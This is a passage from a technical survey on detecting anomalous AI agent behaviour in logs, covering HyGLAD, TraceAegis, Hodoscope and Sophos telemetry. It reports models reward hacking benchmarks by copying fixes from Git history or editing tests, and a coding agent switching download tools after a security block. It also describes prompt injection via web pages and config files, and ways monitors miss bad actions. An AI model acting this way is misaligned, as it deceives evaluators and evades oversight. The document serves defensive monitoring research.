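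HyGLAD was compared with seven deep-learning detectors that learn without labelled anomalies: DeepSVDD, RDP, RCA, NeuTraL, ICL, DIF and SLAD. Recall is the share of bad events that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged events that are bad. F1 combines the two into one score, which is high only if both are high. The last column gives the best F1 among the seven detectors, with either default or tuned settings.

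| Dataset | Test events | Anomalous | HyGLAD precision | HyGLAD recall | HyGLAD F1 | Best other F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 277,118 | 39% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 (NeuTraL) |
| Flask | 483,155 | 43% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.51 (NeuTraL) |
| Live | 485,404 | 42% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 (DeepSVDD) |
| Out | 11,269 | 11% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 (NeuTraL) |
| BETH | 156,318 | 6% | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.95 (NeuTraL, RCA) |

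HyGLAD did far better on the three new datasets and worse on the other two. The paper claims 1.2 times the precision of the next best method, but a plain average over the five datasets gives HyGLAD about 0.80 and the tuned NeuTraL about 0.81. HyGLAD's advantage is in recall, where it averages 0.93 and the tuned NeuTraL averages 0.63. HyGLAD kept the same settings throughout, while the researchers tuned the other methods on some of the test data, so tuning did not tilt the comparison in HyGLAD's favour.

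HyGLAD's poor result on BETH could recur on agent logs. BETH contains many network addresses and port numbers, which HyGLAD's expressions do not generalise well, so HyGLAD flagged any new address as an anomaly. Its precision was 0.13, which means roughly 60,000 false alarms, or about 40% of the harmless test events. Agents also produce many new addresses, temporary file names and process numbers, so someone would need to normalise these before running HyGLAD.

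The high scores on the other datasets also depend on how common anomalies were. Falcon's figures imply that HyGLAD flagged about 0.6% of harmless events, which barely affects the score when 39% of the events are bad. In the example week of 100,000 agent events, nearly all of them harmless, the same rate would leave about 600 harmless events to review. The analyst had 900 events left after two rounds of writing rules by hand and 200 after three.

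More importantly, the researchers did not compare HyGLAD with a simple list of past events. Such a list would have at least the same recall, because HyGLAD accepts every event in its training log and some others. Generalising can therefore improve only precision, and the tests do not show by how much.

HyGLAD needs little computing power. It processed about 18,000 Falcon events a second on one processor core, compared with about 2,100 for NeuTraL on a graphics processor. At that speed, HyGLAD could check Elastic's 13 million events in about 12 minutes.

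### Rules drafted by a language model

A language model can draft suppression rules from a sample of the remainder. Unlike the other methods, it may be able to identify what a command does, so it does not have to treat familiar events as harmless. It also needs to run only once per pattern, whereas a model that triages the remainder has to run on each new batch.

Suppose an analyst gives a model 20 of the week's 4,000 downloads from the package index and asks for a rule. It could reasonably draft either of these:

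```
^curl
^curl -O https://index\.example/[a-z0-9._-]+\.whl$
```

The first rule matches every command that begins with "curl", while the second matches only downloads of library files from the index. If she runs each rule as a search before using it, as Debian recommends, the first returns 4,001 commands and the second returns 4,000. The extra command is the download from the unknown host.

That test works only because the log already contains a suspicious download. In a week without one, both rules would return the same 4,000 commands. So she should also test the draft on commands she makes up, such as a download from another host, and reject it if it matches any of them. The model can suggest some of these commands, but it may overlook the same cases it missed when drafting the rule.

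Published research mostly covers tasks related to drafting suppression rules. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on language models and logs, collected up to November 2025. It sorts the work into seven tasks, from writing the code that produces logs to summarising the logs, but drafting suppression rules is not among them. About two thirds of the entries concern anomaly detection or log parsing, which includes extracting templates.

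In *LogSemFuse*, Jabri, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested rules that a language model wrote from logs. They started with sessions (groups of related log lines) already labelled as normal or anomalous. Their program clusters the anomalous sessions by the events they contain and gives the language model a few typical sessions from each cluster. The model describes what went wrong and proposes rules for recognising it. An ordinary program then applies the rules to new sessions, so reusing them takes little compute.

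The researchers added this system to four existing detectors and tested it on three public collections of server logs. It recovered 98.8% of the anomalous sessions the detectors had missed. Besides the rules, the system also used short event sequences and a language model's judgement of each session, so that figure does not measure how well the rules work by themselves.

The result is also hard to apply to suppression because these rules flag bad sessions, so one that is too broad causes false alarms instead of hiding events. Neither LogSemFuse's evaluation nor the review's list of tasks covers suppression rules for agent logs, so they don't show how often a model would draft a rule that hides something harmful. Until someone measures this, a person should approve each draft, especially since an agent's commands can contain text from a hostile web page meant to influence the model.

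### Readability and upkeep

| Method | What a reviewer reads | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Template mining | Short templates with asterisks for the varying words | Approve templates that are new or have changed |
| First-seen detection | A list of known values, with no reason given for each | Mostly automatic, as new values enter and old ones expire |
| HyGLAD | Rules that combine an expression for each field | Retrain when normal behaviour changes |
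| Language-model drafts | Rules, with an explanation if the analyst asks for one | Test and approve drafts for new patterns |

A readable rule helps only if someone reads it. A first-seen list is simple, but Falcon's events involved 138,292 different resources, and nobody would check a list that long. HyGLAD's expressions are each harder to read, but there are fewer of them, and each one shows which users may do what. A template is easy to read but can mislead, because the asterisk in `curl -O *` hides the only part of the command that matters. The reviewer should see a few of the original events alongside the template.

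First-seen detection needs the least work after a software update, since it reports each new value once and then accepts it, but it does so even if the analyst ignored the report. HyGLAD is intended for systems whose normal behaviour stays the same. If a coding agent gets a new model or set of tools, HyGLAD may need retraining, and the new training log would need checking too. Rules drafted by a language model leave the most work for the analyst, but she can discard a bad one without relearning the others.

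### When the training log already contains bad behaviour

Many detectors start from a log that is supposed to contain only normal behaviour. For example, *K4* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes its detector as fully unsupervised, meaning it does not learn from labelled anomalies. But the detector judges new log entries by their distance from a reference set of only normal entries, so someone has to separate those entries from the rest. Researchers can do this using the labels in public datasets. A company that has just installed agents has no labels, and its baseline may be contaminated, meaning it already includes bad behaviour.

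The methods differ in how they handle the set-up file from the first section, which has made agents print the database password in every run since their first week. A template miner gives the print command a template with a very high count, so an analyst who approves common templates without reading them will suppress it. First-seen detection never reports the command because it was in the set from the beginning. HyGLAD generates a rule that accepts it. A language model might flag the command as dangerous, provided normalisation has not replaced the relevant part with a placeholder.

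A single bad event can be enough to make either method accept similar events later. First-seen detection treats a value as known after one occurrence, although the value can expire later. HyGLAD ignores how often an event occurs, so it accepts an operation that happened once as readily as one that happened a million times. If user 2 in the cloud example had deleted the computer once during training, perhaps because someone had stolen the account, HyGLAD would accept later deletions by that user. In the simplified calculation, user 2's similarity to user 4 would also rise from 0.09 to 0.13, making the program more likely to merge them and extend the permission to similar names.

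Ferreira and colleagues tested HyGLAD on imperfect training logs by randomly removing, duplicating or reordering up to 99% of the training events for Live. HyGLAD still found all the anomalies, and its F1 fell below 0.90 only after they had removed 70% of the events. Removing normal events makes the program accept less, so it should cause false alarms rather than missed anomalies. Contaminating the logs with bad events would have the opposite effect, but they did not test this.

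An analyst can reduce the risk by reading the baseline's patterns before she approves any. She could also search the baseline for known signs of attack before any program learns from it, or accept a value only after it has appeared on several days and several machines. The last requirement would keep out many isolated bad events, but at Elastic it would also keep out the many outside tool servers with only one or two users. It would not exclude the password command, which runs every day on every machine.

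## What is normal behaviour for an AI agent?

Even a baseline that contains nothing bad can poorly predict what an agent will do next week. Baselines work well for a mail server because its program makes it do the same few things every day. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such software, which mostly follows fixed logic, with agents, which depend on the partly random output of a language model. Many agents also plan a new series of steps for each task and revise it as they go.

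### Servers, employees and agents

Suppose two developers each ask a coding agent to rename a function throughout a project. One agent makes the change with `sed`, a text-editing command. The other writes a short Python script, runs it and deletes it. Both agents complete the task, but a filter whose baseline contains only the first method would flag the second as new, and the deleted script might look like an attempt to hide something. Normalising file names and process numbers does not help, because the two methods differ in much more than those details.

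Employees vary too, but they have habits a security team can use, such as regular hours and a familiar set of applications. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive at Exabeam, which sells behaviour monitoring, points out that an agent may have good reason to be active at 3 am or to contact dozens of services within seconds, either of which would look suspicious in an employee's account. Activity at an unusual hour can still be suspicious if the agent runs only when its developer starts it, but a burst of activity is much weaker evidence against an agent than against a person.

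The past activity of the person an agent works for may not help either. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* notes that an agent may open a system this person never uses directly. If a sales manager asks why a delivery is late, the agent might query the warehouse database under that manager's name for the first time. Whether this is a problem depends on the request, as with the `.env` file in the earlier example.

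A new model or revised instructions can also change the behaviour of every copy of an agent on the same day, whereas people change their habits slowly and one at a time.

### Coding agents that look like intruders

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes how coding agents trigger rules written to catch human intruders. Sophos sells security software that detects behaviour typical of attacks. Some of its rules block an action, while others only record it. For seven days in June 2026, Sophos collected the rule matches that AI agents caused on its customers' Windows computers. It grouped the matches by the attack tactic each rule was meant to catch, and counted machines instead of events so that one agent repeating a command would not dominate the results.

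| Blocking rules | Share | Recording rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to stored credentials | 56.2% | Evasion of security software | 38.5% |
| Running suspicious code | 28.8% | Contact with a possible attacker's server | 34.0% |
| Running little-known programs | 4.1% | Running suspicious code | 11.1% |
| All others | 10.9% | All others | 16.4% |

Within the credentials group, 42.6% of the matches came from the most common rule, which detects programs that decrypt the login data a browser has saved. One cause was GStack, an add-on that lets coding agents control a browser. When Claude Code used it, the add-on ran a command that decrypted this data, apparently to automate a browser session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but thinks the alert was justified because a thief would do the same thing.

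In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official site. It used certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos's software blocked several attempts over ten minutes, and Codex then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that attackers misuse in the same way. Changing tools after a block used to help distinguish a live intruder from a simple malicious script, but Sophos now sees harmless agents do it routinely.

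The percentages show only how common each alarm is relative to the others. They cannot show how often an agent sets off an alarm, because Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents. Sophos also omits the machine counts behind the percentages. Those in the table's first column could have come from a total of just 73 machines, and those for the credential rules from just 47, although much larger totals would fit too. The data cover one company's customers, one operating system and one week, and Sophos calls them a first pass.

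Sophos also did not establish that every action was harmless. Cursor, for example, tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not see what the script did. An analyst who built a baseline from that week would have to decide whether to accept such events as normal. The Hacker News, a security news site, suggests relaxing the rules for retried downloads and oddly formatted commands when they come from a known agent, but keeping the rules on stored credentials. That seems sensible, although any exemption for agents also covers an agent that an attacker controls.

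### What security teams say about their own baselines

Companies differ in how well they think they can establish what is normal for their agents. In November 2026 Abnormal AI, a security company, published a survey in which 46% of security professionals said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal. The survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew, a technology news site. Help Net Security reported that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, leaving about one in seven in between.

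News reports describe the main result differently. Geller (2026) wrote in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* that the 46% were unable to establish safe baselines, which is slightly stronger than what they told Abnormal AI. IT Brew wrote that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour, but that figure may come from a separate question.

Some other answers in the same survey are hard to reconcile with this result. 87% of respondents said their teams had mostly or fully put behavioural baselines into operation. About 72% thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts, a category that includes agents, than from people. Yet only about half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Respondents were rating themselves, and the survey did not test whether those who felt effective could identify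 a bad action.

Abnormal AI also sells this kind of monitoring. Six weeks before the survey came out, Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026) described the company's new product for detecting unexpected agent behaviour. The company advertises a baseline for each tool and agent. The survey is therefore better evidence that many security teams feel unprepared than of how many are unprepared.

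Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, gave IT Brew a plausible explanation for the difficulty. Many companies lack a good inventory of their agents and do not know who is responsible for each one. They would have to fix that before they could profile their agents.

### Learning normal behaviour from tool calls

Software can learn a useful profile of normal behaviour for some agents. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns the order and logic of normal traces and reports new traces that break either. The system reads the traffic at a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that records each tool call's input, output and place in the sequence. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company may be unable to obtain.

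The paper's main example is an agent that tells patients which hospital departments to visit. The agent fetches a list of symptoms that the system recognises, submits the patient's symptoms to get recommended departments, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs two checklists, which the agent can fetch in either order:

```
symptom list → recommendation → orthopaedics → psychiatry
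symptom list → recommendation → psychiatry → orthopaedics
```

#### The hierarchy

A plain list of normal sequences would need both orders, and 24 orders for a patient visiting four departments. TraceAegis avoids this by putting each tool on a level, with level 1 at the top. A tool starts on the level that matches its earliest position in any trace. The program then adjusts the levels so that no tool is more than one level below the tool before it in a trace. If a trace returns to a tool on a higher level, the program moves any lower tools that came before it up to that level. Moving a tool can affect other traces that contain it, so the program repeats these steps until no levels change.

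In the example, the symptom list is on level 1, the recommendation on level 2 and both departments on level 3. TraceAegis then splits each trace into units that contain one tool from each level. Both of the traces above give the same two units:

```
symptom list → recommendation → orthopaedics
symptom list → recommendation → psychiatry
```

#### The behavioural rules

Next, a language model reads each unit along with its inputs and outputs. It names the main action and writes one set of conditions for each tool call. For example, if a patient with knee pain was referred to orthopaedics, the model could write a rule that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. A second prompt merges the rules from units with the same sequence of tools. If patients with arm pain were also referred to orthopaedics, the merged rule allows either symptom.

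The second prompt tells the model to keep conditions that appear in most of the examples and remove outliers. This gives some protection against a contaminated baseline, because one wrong referral should drop out of the merged rule. The model might also remove a rare but legitimate symptom, which would cause a false alarm the next time a patient reported it.

#### Checking a new trace

TraceAegis splits a new trace into units and checks whether each has occurred before. It reports the trace if any unit is new, such as when the agent asks for an orthopaedics checklist before it fetches the symptom list. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the conditions with those in the merged rule. For example, if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace passes the first check because the agent has often used those tools in that order, but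 it fails the second because foot pain is not a reason to go there.

The second check is lenient. Two sets of conditions match if one item from each means roughly the same thing, and the model is prompted to ignore extra items that do not affect the main action. An attacker might be able to hide a bad value next to a good one, much as Johnson warned in 1996 that a harmless keyword could hide a hostile log line. TraceAegis also cannot detect whether the agent understood the patient. If a patient describes chest pain and the agent submits "cough", the agent's later actions can all be consistent with the wrong symptom.

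#### How well it did

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained new sequences of tools, for instance because a user asked the agent to search for sensitive files or a tool's response contained a command to ignore the agent's instructions. The other half used familiar sequences wrongly, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

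They ran TraceAegis with five language models and compared it with each model working alone. The table shows the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The paper's introduction swaps the best scores for the two agents, so these figures come from its results.

| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
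| Gemini-2.0-Flash-001 | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |

TraceAegis improved every score, mainly by catching more abnormal traces. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent, the number of missed traces fell from 67 to 9. False alarms rose from about 6 to 23, judging by the reported precision.

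On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis detected new sequences more reliably than familiar ones used wrongly. It caught all 150 new sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 wrong uses, depending on the model. On the clinic agent, the two counts never differed by more than seven traces, and with four of the five models TraceAegis caught slightly more wrong uses than new sequences. The hierarchy contributed more to detection than the behavioural rules. In the clinic test with GPT-OSS-120B, the F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.892 when Liu and colleagues removed the rules from TraceAegis, and to 0.499 when they removed the hierarchy.

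These scores come from a test in which half the traces appear to have been abnormal. In the best clinic result, TraceAegis flagged about 10 of 300 normal traces. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 normal requests a day would get about 33 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real problems.

The abnormal traces may also have been easy to recognise. Normal clinic traces had 4.67 tool calls on average, while abnormal traces had 3.41 if the sequence was new and 6.63 if a familiar sequence was used wrongly. A program that only counted calls might have caught some of them, but Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis only with language models. Their description of the test also omits what information about normal behaviour those models had when working alone. Newer models might need less help.

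A second test used a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's security testers tampered with the agent's work, for example by hiding text in a configuration file that made it write its report before checking the running program. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences. This is better evidence that the method works outside a constructed benchmark, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

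### Would the profile carry over to a coding agent?

All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow. The purchasing agent, for example, submits each request through one or more of 48 submission tools. Judging by the reported scores, Liu and colleagues probably kept about 1,000 normal traces for learning, which would average at least 20 examples per tool.

A coding agent does much of its work through a single tool that can run any shell command. If TraceAegis used tool names, it would treat listing a folder and deleting a database as the same step. Using the name of the program each command runs would separate them, but the hierarchy also poorly handles the way a coding agent repeats its steps.

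Suppose that in every normal trace an agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, then does all three again before it submits the code. Because the agent returns to reading after it has edited and tested, the algorithm moves all three steps to level 1. Submission ends up on level 2, and each trace splits into these units:

```
read → submit
edit → submit
test → submit
```

Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and submits the code without testing. Its trace contains only the first two units, and both are familiar. The first check would accept the trace, and the second would have no test results to examine. The profile has lost the rule about order that the developer cares about most. It should still catch an agent that edits the code after submitting it.

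The profile of a narrow business agent therefore does not work for a coding agent as a whole. It could still suit parts of the coding agent's work that are done in a fixed order, such as releasing a new version to customers. For the rest of the work, rules that suppress individual benign patterns require fewer assumptions about what the agent will do next.

### What an update does to the baseline

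Updating an agent's model can make harmless behaviour look new. If the new model searches files with `rg` where the old one used `grep`, thousands of routine searches will look unfamiliar. An analyst can deal with these in a few minutes because they share a program name. It takes longer if the new model composes its commands differently throughout, because the analyst has to judge each new form separately.

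Sophos had this problem with a rule, more than five years old, that looked for an unusual way of formatting text that attackers used to disguise commands. Coding agents began to write commands with similar formatting, so Sophos had to narrow the rule. An agent's behaviour can also change while its name and model stay the same. For example, a developer who installs GStack gives the agent the ability to decrypt browser data.

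The opposite problem, a suppression rule that outlasts the behaviour it was written for, is harder to notice. Suppose an old version of an agent routinely uploaded crash reports to an outside server, and the new version does not. An upload to that server would now be strange, but the old rule still removes it. TraceAegis has this weakness because new traces can add relationships between tools to its profile but never remove any. After several updates, the profile would allow sequences from every past version. Liu and colleagues did not test it on an agent that had changed.

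One remedy is to start a new baseline after each update. Elastic's log would help because it records the model for every event, but a company would also have to record the version of the agent's instructions and add-ons. If the analyst approved a rule because listing a folder is harmless, the rule remains valid whichever model lists the folder. She does need to recheck the usual counts, the order of steps and any rule she justified only by past frequency.

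She can also do some of this before the update reaches everyone, by running both versions on the same tasks and reading the patterns that only the new version produces. The tool Hodoscope uses a related idea to compare groups of agents.

### One baseline per agent, per task or per company?

A baseline for a single agent can be strict, but it accumulates patterns slowly. Suppose a company has 50 agents that share five types of task equally and each produce 20 traces a week. A harmless pattern occurs at random in 1% of all traces. The table shows the chance that the pattern is still missing from a new baseline, and so would cause a false alarm the next time it occurs.

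| Baseline covers | Traces per week | Missing after one week | Missing after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 | 82% | 45% |
| One task type | 200 | 13% | less than 0.1% |
| The whole company | 1,000 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

If the company updates its agents every month, the baselines for single agents will never be close to complete. These baselines make the most sense for an agent that does one job for a long time, like the one in the clinic.

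They also require the company to know which agent did what. In a survey of 228 security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that more than two thirds of organisations (68%, according to Inc. Russia) could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. More than half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. When an agent uses an employee's access, the log may show only the employee's account. Short-lived agents are even harder to assess because they are gone before they have any history to compare with. Help Net Security reported that a security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine.

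When an agent has no history to compare against, a written statement of what it may do could serve instead. Exabeam's open-source program Praxen checks an agent's permissions and tools against such a statement before the agent goes into service, and an analyst could use the same statement to judge the agent's first events. Somebody has to write the statement, though, and for a coding agent it would probably have to be broad.

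A baseline for each task type has more data and also addresses the `.env` problem, because reading the file can count as normal for some tasks and not for others. Assigning each trace to the right type is difficult. A program could assign the type from the developer's request or the ticket describing the work, but it should do so before the agent reads anything from outside. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a web page could change the apparent task to one that permits the harmful action. Some requests also combine several types, such as fixing a fault and then releasing the new version.

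A company-wide baseline fills fastest and needs no labels. But like a shared first-seen baseline, it treats an action as normal for every agent once any agent has done it. That is fine for listing a folder but not for reading passwords or changing the payroll database.

A company could use the same rules for all coding agents to filter out patterns that are harmless in any task, and compare sensitive actions with what is normal for that type of task. If the task is unknown, the sensitive actions should stay in the filtered log so that an analyst can check what the developer asked for.

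## Can comparing groups of agents replace a list of normal patterns?

A baseline compares an agent with its own past behavior, which is little help if the agent is new or has just changed. An analyst can also compare agents with each other. If agents running five different models all list folders, read files and run tests, she can skip those steps without writing a rule for each, and look at what one model does more often than the others.

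*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an open-source tool from Carnegie Mellon University that works this way. The groups can be different models doing the same tasks, or one model working under different conditions. Hodoscope draws a map of everything the agents did, highlights the areas where one group is unusually active, and suggests an order in which a person should read that group's events, but it does not decide which events are harmful.

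### From commands to a map

First, a language model summarises each event in two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The command `sed -n '360,380p' django/apps/registry.py`, which prints 21 lines of a file, becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The model is instructed to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, and to note when an action failed.

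This normalises actions by meaning. Unlike placeholders, it could give the same summary to an agent that renames a function with `sed` and one that does it with a Python script. But it can also remove the detail that matters. For example, a download from the usual package index and a download from an unknown host might both become "Downloaded a file / For installing a library".

An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists. A method called t-SNE uses these lists to place every event on a flat map. It is designed to keep events with similar lists close together, but long distances on the map mean little. To stop the largest group from dominating the layout, Hodoscope adds copies of events from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, then discards the copies afterwards.

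Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's events cover the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every event and averages the hills into a surface that is high where the group's events are close together. Because of the averaging, a group doesn't get a higher surface just by having more events.

### The density difference

To find what is distinctive about a group, Hodoscope subtracts the average density of the other groups:

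```
Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of f_g'(p) over all other groups g') / (K − 1)
```

Here p is a point on the map, g is the group under study, and f_g(p) is that group's density at p. The symbol g' stands for each of the other groups in turn, and K is the number of groups. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue.

Suppose there are three groups, and all file reads fall in one small area of the map while all commands that browse a project's history fall in another. If each area has size 1, a group's density in an area is the share of that group's events that fall there.

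| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| File reads | 300 (0.30) | 680 (0.34) | 1,280 (0.32) |
| History commands | 80 (0.08) | 20 (0.01) | 120 (0.03) |

For group A, the difference is 0.30 − (0.34 + 0.32)/2 = −0.03 for file reads and 0.08 − (0.01 + 0.03)/2 = 0.06 for history commands. File reads are far more common, but the analyst would see the history commands in red.

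Group C ran the most history commands, yet its difference is 0.03 − (0.08 + 0.01)/2 = −0.015. If these commands are a way of cheating, C is cheating too, but only A's map highlights them. The differences at any point add up to zero across the groups, so at least one group's difference must be zero or lower, however badly all the groups behave.

Subtraction also favours common behaviour. An activity that makes up 6% of one group's events and 5% of everyone else's scores 0.01. An activity that makes up 0.5% of one group's events and never occurs elsewhere scores only 0.005, though it is arguably more suspicious.

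Finally, Hodoscope ranks each group's events for review. The event with the largest density difference comes first. Hodoscope then repeatedly picks the event with the highest score, which is its weight multiplied by its distance on the map from the nearest event already chosen. Events with positive differences get weights from 0.1 to 1, and those with negative differences get weights from 0 to 0.1. For example, a history command with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.2, while a different kind of event with a weight of 0.4 at a distance of 3 scores 1.2 and comes next. The reviewer therefore sees several kinds of distinctive behaviour instead of 80 similar commands in a row.

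### The Commit0 flaw

Hodoscope's most useful result so far is the discovery of a flaw, previously unknown to its developers, in the Commit0 benchmark. Commit0 removes most of the code from a real software library, and an agent has to write it again. The original code was still stored in Git, the program that most developers use to track versions of their code, so an agent could list earlier versions with `git log`, print the missing code with `git show`, and copy it.

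Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on the benchmark. The map for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of Git commands, and the events in it showed the agent finding and copying the original code. The researchers counted 163 of this model's 940 events, or 17%, as exploiting the Git history.

The traces came from OpenHands, which develops a coding agent and publishes scores for different models. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports that the fix was to give agents a copy of the project without its history. OpenHands then ran the benchmark again:

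| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost most of its score and took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself, but it is weaker for the other four models. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks, and a drop of about 12.5 points means a model solved two fewer. Agents can vary by that much from one run to the next. Neubig takes the drops as a sign that several models used the history to some degree, which is plausible, but the table doesn't include the other ten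 models that Hodoscope compared.

### Two known problems

The other two tests checked whether Hodoscope could find cheating that researchers had already documented. One used *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. For example, a test might require a function to say that 7 is not a prime number. The agent is told to follow the written description and to stop if a test is wrong, so an agent that passes must have cheated. On tasks based on the benchmark SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests.

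The Hodoscope test compared about 7,000 events from GPT-5 working on the original tasks with about 26,000 from the same model working on the impossible ones. The map showed separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code, and storing hidden information to return different answers to the same question. The researchers needed to read only 12 events to find all three.

The second known problem was on SWE-bench itself, where agents fix bugs that developers have already fixed in real projects. In the first evaluation of the model IQuest-Coder-V1, an outdated set-up left the later fixes in the Git history. Hodoscope compared this model with four others and showed a cluster of `git log` commands that contained 79 of the model's 4,006 events (2.0%).

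Zhong and colleagues describe these checks as blind, but two of the researchers had also written the ImpossibleBench paper and already knew how GPT-5 cheated. The Commit0 result is better evidence that the tool helps people find something new.

### How much a reviewer has to read

To measure the effort saved, the researchers wrote fixed rules to identify clear cases of cheating and recorded how far down the ranking the first such case appeared. They repeated each test ten times, using a random half of the events from each group. The table gives the average position and its standard deviation across the ten runs.

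| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With older, cheaper models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

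Hodoscope reached a clear case 6 to 23 times sooner than random sampling. The random-sampling figure for each run is an average over 100 random orders, so a single reviewer reading at random could reach a clear case much sooner or later than the average.

The second row is the most relevant to the argument for comparing groups, because it shows a version of Hodoscope that ranked events using only the density of the group under study. Removing the comparison made almost no difference on Commit0 and SWE-bench, presumably because the Git commands already formed a dense cluster within their own group. Comparison mattered a great deal only on ImpossibleBench, where the rule for cheating matched 1.1% of events. Even there, the result without comparison varied so much between runs that 62 is a rough estimate at best.

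Summaries helped most on SWE-bench. Without them, the map may group events by project instead of by what the agent was doing. The cheaper models did about as well as the standard ones, which suggests the method does not depend on the newest language model.

The researchers used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to rank a group's events by how poorly they fit the other groups' clusters. Even with the setting that worked best on each test, it did worse than random order on SWE-bench. Harmless oddities, like the picture-file transfers in Ranum's log, can also fit the other groups poorly, and HDBSCAN cannot distinguish them from a habit that one group repeats.

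These positions may overstate Hodoscope's performance, because the rule for SWE-bench counted every `git log` or `git show` command as cheating. There were 132 such events, and agents also use these commands for honest work. The first clear case also helps only if the reviewer recognises it. On average, only 1.3 of the first 20 events in Hodoscope's ranking matched the rules on SWE-bench, and 1.2 on ImpossibleBench, compared with 0.7 and 0.2 in random order.

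### When a single event looks routine

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to judge whether an event or trace is suspicious. In one trace, IQuest-Coder-V1 used `git log` to retrieve a fix. Zhong and colleagues showed that command to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the known exploit and asked again, Claude immediately identified the problem.

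This is one judge and one event, so it doesn't show how often judges make this mistake. The first answer was also reasonable, because developers run `git log` all the time and a person who saw only that command would probably not flag it. An analyst writing suppression rules might well include `git log` in her first round. With Hodoscope, she would see that one model runs the command far more than the others, which gives her a reason to read the traces and see what the agent did next.

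She can then add what she learns to a judge's prompt. The researchers added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's ImpossibleBench map to a prompt that already told judges to look for cheating. They measured the chance that a judge would rate a random cheating trace as more suspicious than a random honest one. It rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini and from 68% to 71% for GPT-4.1, but fell from 97% to 93% for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest traces, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those particular tricks. Anyone who adds examples to a judge's prompt should therefore retest the judge on other kinds of cheating.

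### Is bad behaviour distinctive?

Hodoscope assumes that harmful behaviour is more common in some groups than others. Cursor's tests of coding models are a good example of this. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to audit 731 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out.

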